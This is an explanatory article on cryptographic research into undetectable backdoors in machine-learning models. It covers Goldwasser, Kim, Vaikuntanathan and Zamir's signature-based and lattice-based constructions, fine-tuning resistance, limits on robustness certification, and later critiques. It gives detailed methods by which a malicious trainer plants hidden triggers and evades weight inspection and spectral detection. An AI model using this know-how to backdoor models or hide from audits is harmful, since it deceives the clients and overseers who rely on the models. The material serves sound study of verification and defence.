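# Vinod Vaikuntanathan on undetectable backdoors and the limits of verifying machine-learning models

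## Vaikuntanathan's case for cryptography in AI, and what an undetectable backdoor is

Vinod Vaikuntanathan is a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Some of his recent work concerns what a customer can verify about a machine-learning model someone else trained. In 2022 he, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and Or Zamir proved that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret change the model's output by slightly changing its input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test reveals the backdoor. Which tests this rules out depends on how much of the model the tester can see, and the proofs are far more general for a tester who sees little.

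Vaikuntanathan made his name in other parts of cryptography. He shared the 2022 Gödel Prize, a major award in theoretical computer science, with Zvika Brakerski and Craig Gentry for work on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. He has also worked extensively on lattice-based cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions, and cryptographers build encryption and signature schemes on the difficulty of finding a very short vector in one, which appears to be hard even for a quantum computer. Machine learning is a recent interest, according to the biography that accompanied his 2026 talk *What can Cryptography do for Machine Learning?* at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, where he took his first degree. He is also chief cryptographer of Duality Technologies, which he co-founded with Goldwasser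 and which sells homomorphic encryption products.

### What cryptographers have to offer

In *Cryptography and AI*, his talk at the 2025 Theory of Cryptography Conference (TCC), Vaikuntanathan argued that cryptographers can help make AI trustworthy because of how their field works. Cryptographers define a goal before they try to reach it. They consider an adversary and ask what access she has, what she wants and what would count as success for her. They prove security by reduction, which means showing that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. He calls this the "win-win paradigm" because either the scheme is secure or an attacker has made a mathematical discovery.

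Vaikuntanathan said that combining cryptography with machine learning requires new ideas and new hard problems. His slides describe cryptography as "theory first", adversarial and maximalistic, and machine learning as empirical, optimistic and pragmatic. One of his own results, on embeddings, shows why new assumptions may be needed. An embedding is a trained map that turns an image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get nearby lists. Apple's NeuralHash of 2021 used one to compare images on a phone with images listed in a database. An adversary might alter a listed image until its numbers are far from the original's, or craft an innocent-looking image whose numbers are close to those of a listed one. With Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa, Vaikuntanathan designed a further compression step that withstands both attacks for inputs with bounded whole-number coordinates.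 They could not prove this from the usual cryptographic assumptions, including those about lattices, so they introduced a new one, which he invited the audience to break. Because the assumption is so new, the guarantee deserves less confidence than one based on a problem that has resisted decades of attacks.

The talk also covered a benign use of hidden structure, which backdoors use maliciously. Multiplying an n-by-n matrix by a list of n numbers ordinarily takes about n² steps. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed how to build a "trapdoored" matrix that looks random to every efficient observer but that its builder can multiply by such a list in close to n steps. Using these matrices would speed up any algorithm that relies on random matrices.

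He had mostly bad news about alignment, which he framed as whether a model's goals match ours. Several groups have shown that attackers can get harmful requests and answers past filters placed around a model. He also said that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment". By his own standard this is a serious gap, because a property has to be defined precisely before anyone can prove that a system has it.

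He had explained the worry to a general audience a few months earlier, on *Bringing the Cyber Tea to RSA 2025* (2025), an episode of the podcast Afternoon Cyber Tea about a large security conference. People write ordinary programs, he said, but models are "emergent", and anyone who opens one sees numbers and mostly cannot tell why it gives its answers. Companies still build models into their software supply chains and hand the training to third parties, some of them very small, which he called putting the cart before the horse. In his view, AI security is where cryptography was in the 1920s or '30s, when designers invented ciphers, attackers broke them, and the designers patched them and waited for the next attack. He said cryptographers escaped that cycle in the 1970s, starting with a classic paper by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. He is a "cautious cyber optimist" because of the number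 of able people now working on AI security.

The historical comparison is encouraging but loose. Cryptographers choose a hard problem and design a scheme around it, so they know what their proofs cover. Nobody designs the inner workings of a trained network that way, as Vaikuntanathan's remark about emergent models implies.

Vaikuntanathan (2026) made a somewhat broader claim in the abstract for a seminar on 30 July at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in India. He wrote that cryptography offers frameworks for defining seemingly nebulous ideas, such as privacy, fairness and knowledge, and mechanisms that let a party with little computing power reach certain goals despite interference from a much stronger adversary. A customer who buys a model from a large AI company is in roughly the weaker party's position.

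Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) had already built a course around this outlook, *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, which they taught at MIT that spring with two lectures on backdoors and two on alignment. In the opening lecture, they taught students to define the task, model the adversary, define a secure solution, and then either build one under a stated assumption or prove that none can exist. They treated impossibility proofs as useful in their own right. A researcher who meets one can settle for a weaker definition, assume a weaker adversary or look for new assumptions. The backdoor theorem is an impossibility proof of this kind, and it rules out detection.

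In 2026 the two founded a nonprofit based on the same idea, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their co-founder, Adam Tauman Kalai, left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to help start it. The founders want safety properties that designers specify in advance and can analyse before deployment. RESI says testing is crucial for finding failures but "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent". Two of the three founders had proved a version of that statement for backdoors four years earlier.

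### A bank and its loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that wants to automate its loan decisions to introduce the problem. The bank needs a classifier, a function that gives each input one of a fixed set of labels, here "approve" or "refuse". Each input is a customer's name, age, income, address and loan amount. A training algorithm produces the classifier from labelled examples. Training takes expertise and computing power, so the bank pays a company, called Snoogle in the paper, to do it.

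The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy. It withholds some labelled applications from Snoogle, runs the classifier on them and counts the mistakes. If these applications come from the same distribution as the bank's real customers, the error rate on them is a good estimate of the overall error rate, and Snoogle will find it difficult to lie about it.

However, an average gives almost no information about rare inputs. Suppose a random application triggers some planted misbehaviour with probability p. A test on n random applications then misses the misbehaviour with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays close to 1 as long as n is much smaller than 1/p. For example, suppose the trigger is one particular pattern in 40 bits of the application, and those bits are effectively random in honest applications. Then p is about one in a trillion, and a test on a million applications has roughly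 a one-in-a-million chance of including the trigger. The bank can't keep up by collecting more data, because each bit Snoogle adds to the pattern doubles the number of applications the bank would need.

Dishonest customers, though, are not a random sample. Snoogle could illicitly sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers how to change a few bits of their profile, such as the least significant bits of the loan amount, so that the classifier always approves them. The bank would lose money to these customers even though its classifier had excellent accuracy figures.

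So the bank also has reason to test for robustness, which means checking that no small change to an application flips the answer. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, and researchers have found such examples for a wide range of classifiers that nobody had tampered with. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether the bank can test for robustness as easily as it tests for accuracy, and whether Snoogle can build the model so that the bank learns nothing from any test.

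### Limited testers and hard problems

The answer depends on how much work the tester can do. With unlimited time, the bank could try every possible application and every possible secret. Cryptographers therefore consider only polynomial-time testers, which are algorithms, possibly using random numbers, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every n-bit key takes up to 2ⁿ steps, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n and is already infeasible for a 256-bit key. Cryptographers also disregard lucky guesses whose probability is negligible, meaning that as n grows, it eventually falls below one divided by any fixed power of n. The chance of guessing an n-bit key is one in 2ⁿ, which is negligible.

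Two distributions P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a sample of one from a sample of the other with more than negligible advantage. In symbols, |Pr[A(P) = 1] − Pr[A(Q) = 1]| is negligible for every polynomial-time algorithm A that outputs 0 or 1.

The distributions may be very different. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short random seed into a long string. From a 256-bit seed, it can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ different strings, a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings. An observer with unlimited time could identify the generator's output by trying every seed, but an efficient observer cannot tell that output from a million coin tosses.

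Cryptographers build such pseudorandom generators from one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. If somebody picks a random x and publishes f(x), where f is a one-way function, no polynomial-time algorithm will find an input that gives the same output, except with negligible probability. One candidate that Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan showed their students is modular exponentiation. A computer can quickly raise a number g to the power x and take the remainder after division by a large prime, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover x from the result. One-way functions are also enough to build secret-key encryption and digital signatures. Nobody has proved that they exist, so theorems that assume them are conditional. The assumption is mild by the field's standards, because nearly all of modern cryptography fails without it.

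A digital signature is a tag on a message. The signer holds a secret signing key and publishes a verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check whether a tag is valid for a given message, but producing a valid tag requires the signing key. Even an attacker who has collected signatures on many messages of her own choosing cannot sign a new one. Valid pairs of message and signature are easy to recognise, extremely rare, and infeasible for anyone but the signer to create. Snoogle's trigger needs much the same properties, and Goldwasser and colleagues built their most general backdoor from signatures.

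Another of their constructions relies on lattice problems. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published AI-found results that include a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, wrote that the attack would need astronomical quantum resources to threaten systems now in use, and that it does not weaken cryptography based on unstructured lattices. She has a stake in the matter through Duality, whose encryption products depend on lattices, but her distinction between the two kinds of lattice is technical. It supports the backdoor's security, because the 2022 proof rests on the difficulty of finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, with no special structure for the attack to use.

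### The definition

Earlier researchers had called backdoors undetectable in a loose sense. Goldwasser and colleagues objected that work without formal definitions and proofs can turn into a cat-and-mouse game, in which one group announces a better detector and another group a better backdoor. Their own definition compares an attack with an honest training algorithm and has these parts:

- Train receives labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h, which gives every input the label −1 or +1.
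- Backdoor receives examples from the same distribution and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key, bk.
- Activate(x; bk) takes an input x and the key and returns an input x′ that is close to x, by some fixed measure of distance, and has the opposite label: h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers that Backdoor produces are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train produces. In the corresponding game, a referee tosses a coin to choose between Train and Backdoor, runs the chosen algorithm, and gives a tester access to the resulting classifier but not to any key. The tester, who may know exactly how Train works, guesses which algorithm the referee ran. Undetectability means that no polynomial-time tester is right noticeably more than half the time.

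If Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, since a tester could otherwise win the game by measuring accuracy. Triggered inputs must therefore be vanishingly rare in D, as they were in the bank's test. Undetectability is also relative to a particular Train, so a backdoor that is undetectable among networks of one design might be detectable among networks of another. As long as the backdoor is undetectable, the attacker may use any method. She may even poison the training data, although Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a tester who can read the weights would usually detect this, because existing statistical defences pick up the traces.

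At TCC in 2025, Vaikuntanathan restated the definition so that Activate also takes a target label y and must return a nearby input to which the model gives that label. He also added a condition, which he called "non-triviality" or "power asymmetry", that finding such an input without the key should be hard.

The informal definition of 2022 had no such clause, which leaves a gap. Many ordinary classifiers have adversarial examples that anyone can find with standard methods. For such a classifier, let Backdoor be the same algorithm as Train, with an empty key, and let Activate be one of the standard methods. Train and Backdoor then produce identical outputs, so no tester can tell them apart, and Activate works. This case meets every condition on the list even though nobody has planted anything, and power asymmetry excludes it.

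### What the tester can see

"Black-box" and "white-box" here refer to the tester's access. (Elsewhere in the literature on attacks they often refer to the attacker's, and Goldwasser and colleagues warn of the difference in a footnote.) A black-box tester can only submit inputs and see outputs, like a customer whose model runs on the provider's servers. A white-box tester has the full description of the model, including its weights, and is limited only by polynomial running time. She can run the model herself and so do everything a black-box tester can, which makes white-box undetectability a much stronger guarantee. If Snoogle delivers the classifier to the bank as a file, engineers who inspect the file may still find a backdoor that is only black-box undetectable.

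The 2022 black-box result holds for every training algorithm, while the white-box results hold only for certain simple networks whose first layer is random. Vaikuntanathan does not always make this distinction when speaking. On Afternoon Cyber Tea he said that users can look at the architecture and the weights and "won't have a clue" that the model contains a backdoor. He and his co-authors had proved this only for those simple networks, and at TCC later that year he listed white-box backdoors for classification models as an open problem.

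Non-replicability concerns a different kind of leak. Suppose the bank, or a rival fraudster, gets hold of some cleaned profiles along with the originals. The backdoor is non-replicable if these pairs do not help an outsider make new triggered inputs. The definition requires only that the pairs give no extra help, because some classifiers have adversarial examples that are easy to find anyway. Power asymmetry is needed for the same reason. Non-replicability has commercial value for Snoogle, since without it a single paying customer could pass the trick on to everyone else.

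A backdoor can be undetectable without being non-replicable. The signature-based backdoor of 2022 is non-replicable but only black-box undetectable. The lattice-based one is white-box undetectable, but it is replicable because anyone who sees a single triggered input alongside its original can learn the secret. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether any natural training procedure allows a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

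### Planted backdoors and natural adversarial examples

If the classifier was right about x, then the triggered input x′ is an adversarial example. Models of this kind tend to have such weaknesses already, so a sceptic might ask what Snoogle gains by planting more. Goldwasser and colleagues gave several answers, some stronger than others.

One difference is that anybody may be able to find and exploit a natural adversarial example, whereas doing so with a planted one requires the backdoor key. This holds fully only if the backdoor is non-replicable or if no triggered input ever leaks.

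Another difference is the size of the change. For inputs with d coordinates, results in high-dimensional geometry show that a random input very probably lies within a distance of about √d of the boundary between the two labels, whatever the classifier. The lattice-based backdoor needs a change of only about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number. With a million coordinates and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the distances are about 4 for the backdoor and 1,000 for the geometric bound. This comparison somewhat overstates the backdoor's advantage, because the geometric results give only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and a carelessly trained network may well have natural adversarial examples much closer than that.

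Backdoors can also survive an audit of the training process. A provider might prove to the client, step by step, that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. It can still plant a backdoor by tampering with the training randomness, the random numbers the algorithm uses to set its initial weights.

Undetectable backdoors have their widest consequences for models that should have no adversarial examples. If an ideal training algorithm that guarantees robust classifiers can be undetectably backdoored, then there is also a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, but which no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one. Any efficient robustness test that passes the robust classifiers must therefore pass the backdoored ones too. The signature construction extends this argument to every training algorithm, including future ones, when the certifier can only query the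 model. If the certifier can read the weights, the argument covers only algorithms for which someone has built a white-box backdoor.

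## Backdoors that input-output testing cannot find

If the bank can only query its loan classifier, Snoogle can hide a backdoor in a classifier of any type. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this with a construction that attaches a circuit to the original classifier without changing it. The construction needs no training data, so anyone who handles the finished model before it reaches the bank could also add the backdoor.

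### A checksum beside the classifier

Their warm-up version uses a checksum, a simple test on the input. Snoogle divides the input's d coordinates into n groups of roughly equal size and picks a secret random bit for each group. For each group, the circuit counts the coordinates that are not negative and checks whether the count is odd or even. The checksum holds if all n results match the secret bits. The backdoored network outputs the original classifier's answer unless the checksum holds, in which case it outputs the sign of one particular coordinate.

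For any given input, the chance that the checksum holds is 2⁻ⁿ over the random choice of secret bits. Someone who knows those bits can easily make it hold by setting the output coordinate to the sign she wants, then flipping the sign of one other coordinate in each group with the wrong parity. This takes at most n + 1 sign flips, and no coordinate changes in size. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest an n such as 2,048, with d much larger.

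This version has two faults. Anyone who reads the network can see that it has a backdoor and copy the secret bits. The triggered inputs also reveal the secret, because they all satisfy the same n linear equations in the signs of the coordinates. An outsider with enough varied examples can solve for the equations and make new triggered inputs. Both faults arise because recognising a trigger takes the same knowledge as making one. With digital signatures, the network can recognise a trigger without containing the secret needed to make one.

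### Signing a loan application

In the full construction, the circuit reads an input as three parts: w, the bulk of the application; y, a single bit for the desired answer; and σ, a candidate signature of n bits. It contains the verification key vk but not the signing key. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored one is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature on (w, y) under vk, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

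The signing key is the backdoor key. To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle leaves w unchanged, sets y, signs the two together and writes the signature into the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

Suppose an application has only 40 bits, of which 31 make up w, one is y and eight are σ, and +1 means "approve". A customer whom the bank would refuse pays Snoogle for help. The last eight bits of her application are 01110100. Snoogle sets y to 0, signs the application and gets 10110010, so four of the eight bits change. The circuit verifies the signature and the network outputs "approve".

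Eight bits are far too few in practice. If every message has exactly one valid signature, a random application passes the check with probability 1/256, and a bank that tests a thousand of them should expect about four to pass. With 256 bits, the probability is about 10⁻⁷⁷. A bank that tested a billion random applications every second for a century would have less than one chance in 10⁵⁸ of finding one that passes.

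The input must have room for the message and signature. Goldwasser and colleagues note that it has to be longer than the security parameter, the number that sets how hard the signatures are to forge. A loan form with five fields probably doesn't contain hundreds of bits that a customer could change without anyone noticing, so the attack suits images or long records better. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for image classifiers that hides the message and signature in the least significant bits of the pixels.

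### Why a successful tester would be a forger

The figure of 10⁻⁷⁷ applies to random applications, but a clever tester would choose her queries. Goldwasser and colleagues rule out every efficient strategy by showing that any that worked could be used to forge a digital signature.

The classifiers h and h̃ give the same answer to every input that lacks a valid signature. Until the tester submits an input that has one, she sees exactly the same answers whichever classifier she is querying. For any tester T, therefore,

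|Pr[T outputs 1 on h] − Pr[T outputs 1 on h̃]| ≤ Pr[T submits a validly signed input].

Suppose an efficient tester can tell the two classifiers apart with a noticeable advantage. A forger who has only the verification key can train an honest classifier, attach the signature check to it, let the tester query the result, and run the check on each query himself. With noticeable probability, one of the queries contains a valid signature, which gives him a forgery. If the signature scheme is secure, no such tester exists.

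The last bits of real applications also don't have to be random. If honest applications passed the check noticeably often, a forger could produce signatures just by sampling applications.

The argument also holds for someone who has the full description of h̃, because the forger also has the verification key. The description may reveal that the model contains a backdoor, but the person reading it cannot efficiently find any input on which the model differs from the original.

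If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The theorem needs no other assumption because one-way functions are enough to build secure signatures.

### Leaked profiles

The backdoor is also non-replicable. Suppose a rival has the model file and can have Snoogle clean as many profiles as she likes, choosing each after seeing the previous one cleaned. She succeeds if she finds two nearby inputs with different labels, neither of which is a cleaned profile she received. (The published definition excludes only one of the two, so she could succeed by presenting a cleaned profile and its original in reverse order. The proof needs the condition for both.) Non-replicability means that for every such rival, some efficient attacker who has the model but no cleaned profiles succeeds almost as often.

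If either of the rival's two inputs carried a valid signature, she would have had to forge it. Almost certainly, then, neither does, and she has found an ordinary adversarial example of the original classifier. The cleaned profiles gave her no advantage, because an attacker without them can find such an example the same way. He generates his own pair of keys, replaces the verification key in a copy of the model with his own, and runs the rival's method on the copy, signing a cleaned profile himself whenever the method needs one. The resulting pair triggers neither his signature check nor Snoogle's, so it also works on Snoogle's model.

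This proof needs a slightly stronger signature than usual, one that nobody can turn into another valid signature on the same message. Otherwise the rival could alter a few bits of a cleaned profile's signature and get a new input that triggers the backdoor.

In the bank's case, the signature covers the customer's name, income and everything else in w. A friend who copies the last 256 bits into his own application gains nothing, because the signature is not valid for his details. This protection depends on signing the whole application. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), the notes from Vaikuntanathan's April 2026 MIT lecture, describes a simpler circuit that looks for a message and its signature together in the last few coordinates. The friend could copy both, and the trigger would work for him. The image attack by Ngo and colleagues seems to have the same weakness.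 Its signed message consists of a text chosen by the attacker and the image's correct label, so someone could copy the hidden bits from one image to another.

Non-replicability also does not protect against weaknesses the classifier had from the start. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether an outsider can find adversarial examples as strong as those the backdoor provides.

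### What an engineer would see

The checking circuit is visible to someone who reads the network. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (2023), Kim said the circuit might be a piece of Python code that "just says 'If the evil mechanism is triggered, then do something different'". An engineer who found the circuit could delete it but could not trigger it, so she would have no working example to show a court.

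Snoogle could make the circuit less conspicuous by building it from the same kind of parts as the network. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to do this with a lattice-based signature scheme, in which a signature is valid if it satisfies a list of equations between remainders. Four layers are enough:

- The first multiplies each bit of the message by each bit of the signature.
- The second takes weighted sums of these products and applies a sine function, which is close to zero when a sum is close to satisfying its equation.
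- The third turns each result into a yes or a no.
- The fourth checks that every answer is yes.

Adding this check to a network of depth d produces a network of depth max(d, 4), so a network with at least four layers gets no deeper. Goldwasser and colleagues expected the result to look more natural than a general-purpose verification circuit. But they could not prove that the check is undetectable to someone who reads the weights, and the few units that compute sines might make an engineer suspicious.

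Another idea is to obfuscate the model, rewriting it so that it computes the same function but its workings become unintelligible. The standard guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation, is that if two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This guarantee does not apply directly to h and h̃ because they differ on some inputs, although nobody without the signing key can find one. White-box undetectability also requires the model to look like the output of an ordinary training algorithm, and an obfuscated model looks nothing like that. Zamir told Quanta Magazine that such code might still look suspicious, though it would give a malicious trainer plausible deniability. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gets further by adding other cryptographic tools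 and considering networks after obfuscation.

### Fine-tuning the model

A bank that cannot find a backdoor might try to remove it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on the bank's own data. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the model's error, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

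The signature check will usually survive this even if Snoogle does nothing special to protect it. The bank's data contain no valid signatures, so the circuit outputs "no" on every example. If the circuit's last unit is of a common type, small changes to the circuit's weights do not change that output. The calculated effect on the loss is then zero, so gradient descent does not change those weights.

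Goldwasser and colleagues also proved, much more generally, that anyone can convert a neural network into another that computes the same function and that gradient descent leaves unchanged, whatever loss the client chooses. The new network is at most a constant factor larger and one layer deeper. It consists of three copies of the original and a final unit that takes their majority vote. Changing any one weight inside a copy can affect only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the final unit's weights also have no effect, because the copies always agree and the unit's threshold of 3/2 could be anything between 0 and 3. Since no small change to a single weight affects the output, every derivative is zero.

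The proof assumes that each copy outputs exactly 0 or 1, but engineers usually fine-tune networks on graded scores, since gradient descent needs a slope to follow. The result also does not cover a client who changes many weights at once by another method, such as adding random noise, because that could alter two of the three copies.

Goldwasser and colleagues do not discuss what happens if a client fine-tunes such a network and sees no change, but their definitions seem to imply that white-box undetectability then fails. Ordinary training rarely produces a network in which every derivative is exactly zero for every loss, so the client has good evidence that somebody built this one to resist modification. She has not shown that it contains a backdoor, because a vendor might freeze a model that has no backdoor to deter tampering, but she can distinguish it from the output of ordinary training.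 Black-box undetectability is unaffected, since a tester who can only submit inputs cannot calculate derivatives with respect to the weights.

Snoogle would do better to freeze only the checking circuit and leave the rest trainable. Fine-tuning would then improve the classifier as the client expects, while the backdoor stayed in place. A careful client might notice that some weights never change, but that is weaker evidence, because honestly trained networks can also contain units that are inactive on all the available data.

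### Certifying robustness

The signature construction also limits what a robustness certificate can establish. A certifier here is an efficient algorithm that examines a classifier and either certifies it as robust or declines. It is complete if it certifies every robust classifier, and sound if it never certifies one that is not robust. In these terms, the argument against robustness tests has two premises and two steps:

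1. Some training algorithm always produces classifiers with no adversarial examples within a certain distance.
2. Snoogle can backdoor that algorithm so that its triggers stay within the same distance, and no efficient tester with a given kind of access can detect the backdoor.
3. Every input to the backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example, so a sound certifier must decline it.
4. A complete certifier must certify the honest classifiers. A certifier that was both sound and complete would tell honest and backdoored classifiers apart, which contradicts the second premise.

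Taken literally, the first premise fails for any classifier that uses both labels, because if an approved application is changed into a refused one bit by bit, the label must flip at some step. The premise has to be limited to realistic inputs, or to classifiers that may output "don't know". Even then it is demanding, because for random inputs the geometric bound limits robust training to changes smaller than about √d. A signature-based trigger can be far smaller than √d, so it can still fall within the distance a certificate covers.

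The argument also does not require completeness. A sound certifier that sometimes declines robust classifiers must still decline the backdoored ones. Since it cannot distinguish these from honestly trained ones, it must decline nearly all of those too, which would make it safe but useless for that training algorithm.

If a certifier can only query the model, black-box undetectability is enough for the second premise, and the signature construction provides it whenever the inputs have room for a signature. Researchers already have methods that use the weights to prove limits on how much damage small changes can do. The signature construction doesn't block these methods, because the signature-checking circuit is visible in the weights. To get past them, Snoogle would need a white-box undetectable backdoor.

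## Backdoors hidden from someone who can read the weights

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir built two backdoors meant to stay hidden even from someone who inspects the weights. Both work in networks with one hidden layer of random features, whose weights the training algorithm draws at random and never adjusts. The malicious trainer, Snoogle, runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the training randomness. The model contains no checking circuit, so an engineer who reads the file sees the usual architecture and weights that look random.

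### A layer of random cosines

The main construction uses random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It is a cheap approximation to kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. With m hidden units, the network is

h(x) = sgn( w₁·cos(2π(⟨g₁, x⟩ + b₁)) + … + wₘ·cos(2π(⟨gₘ, x⟩ + bₘ)) ).

Here sgn gives the sign of the sum, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The algorithm draws every coordinate of gᵢ from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and every offset bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. It then trains only the output weights wᵢ, using any method for training linear classifiers. The unit's phase is ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ, and the cosine completes one cycle each time the phase rises by 1.

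Snoogle chooses a secret vector bk, the backdoor key, and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as 1.5 or −0.5. To trigger the backdoor, it adds bk to the input. Every phase then moves by some number of whole cycles plus half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every cosine. This reverses the sign of the weighted sum and so flips the label.

Suppose a network has three hidden units with made-up output weights of 1, 2 and 1, and a positive sum means "approve":

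| Unit | Output weight | Phase for x | Cosine for x | ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ | Phase for x + bk | Cosine for x + bk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 1.5 | 1.60 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −0.81 | −0.5 | −0.10 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 2.5 | 3.35 | −0.59 |

For x the sum is 0.81 − 1.62 + 0.59 = −0.22, so the bank refuses the loan. For x + bk it is +0.22, so the bank approves the loan. The sign flips with any other output weights too, so Snoogle can train them honestly.

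In the real construction, the inner products are only approximately half-integers, so the sum does not reverse exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the sum is never extremely close to zero on a valid input. They note that Snoogle could handle any exceptions with standard methods for finding adversarial examples, because those inputs are already near the boundary between the labels.

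### Why the weights look random

Snoogle's weight vectors lie in thin bands spaced evenly along the direction of the key, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The vectors follow an ordinary bell curve in every perpendicular direction. Someone who knew the key's direction would see the bands immediately, but finding that direction appears infeasible.

The evidence for this comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced in 2021. A tester receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector with standard normal coordinates. Either every z is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, or

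z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret direction, γ is a large scaling factor, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The tester has to decide which kind of pairs she has. If somebody takes pairs of the second kind and keeps only those with z close to ½, the remaining vectors y form pancakes of the kind Snoogle needs.

Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in any lattice. This is a worst-case guarantee, meaning that if the lattice problem is hard for quantum computers on even some lattices, random instances of CLWE are hard too. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026), Neekon Vafa and co-authors later found a simpler proof that starts from Learning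 With Errors, the discrete problem behind much of lattice cryptography.

Anyone given a set of vectors can use them as the first layer and finish the training without knowing whether they are ordinary or pancakes. A tester who could distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones could therefore distinguish the two kinds of vectors, and so solve CLWE. The security proof still holds if Snoogle shows the client the training data and the random numbers it used.

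Spectral detection, a common defence, looks for a direction in which a set of vectors varies unusually. It fails here because the bands are narrow and closely spaced under the same bell curve, so the variance along the secret direction is almost exactly the same as along any other. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that the broad class of algorithms that use only averages over the data would need more than polynomial effort on closely related problems. A tester with unlimited time could still find the bands. Collins and colleagues built the backdoor with ordinary numerical software and could not distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones in their statistical tests.

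A smaller key weakens the security guarantee. To keep the change to the input small, Snoogle hides the bands in only k of the d coordinates, where k can be any fixed root of d. The key then changes k coordinates and has length 2√k. With a million coordinates, taking the cube root gives k = 100 and a key of length 20, but the proof then relies on a lattice problem in only 100 dimensions. Taking the tenth root would leave four coordinates, and lattice problems in four dimensions are easy. The theorem shows that detection becomes infeasible as d grows, but not that a very small key is safe in a network of realistic size.

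The other construction uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. The network averages the outputs of its hidden units and compares the average with a threshold. Snoogle draws the first-layer weights with slightly more variance along a secret direction that has few nonzero coordinates. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input raises the average above the threshold, so this backdoor can change an output of −1 to +1 but not the reverse. Detecting the extra variance is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). This problem is presumed hard because it is presumed hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

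### A leaked key

The cosine backdoor is replicable because Snoogle adds the same vector to every input. Subtracting an original profile from its cleaned version gives the key.

A leak, which could come from a single customer who kept her original application, would also let the bank prove tampering. The bank could calculate ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ for every hidden unit and check the fractional parts. They would be scattered between 0 and 1 in an honestly trained network, but all close to ½ in Snoogle's.

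### Attacks without the key

Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn raised a more basic objection. An undetectable backdoor is of little use if outsiders can find equally good adversarial examples without the key, and in the cosine network they can. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa credit the two with this observation in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (July 2026). They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the best attack an efficient outsider can find with the attack the key provides. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder an advantage, and they report that the cosine backdoor's strength is below 1.

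The network's formula suggests why. If an outsider adds a random vector of length 1 to an input, each phase moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of about one full cycle, so each cosine ends up at an essentially unrelated point in its cycle. The weighted sum is then about equally likely to be positive or negative, and a handful of attempts will almost certainly flip the label. A key that changes 100 coordinates is 20 times as long as the outsider's vector. The outsider can also limit the random vector to 100 coordinates, so the key has no advantage in the number of coordinates changed either. Training the output weights for robustness would not help, because the calculation holds for any output weights.

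The ReLU backdoor seems to have a similar problem. The average output of its hidden units grows with the length of the input, so someone without the key can push the average over the threshold by adding almost any long enough vector. Having the key reduces the necessary length by only a constant factor.

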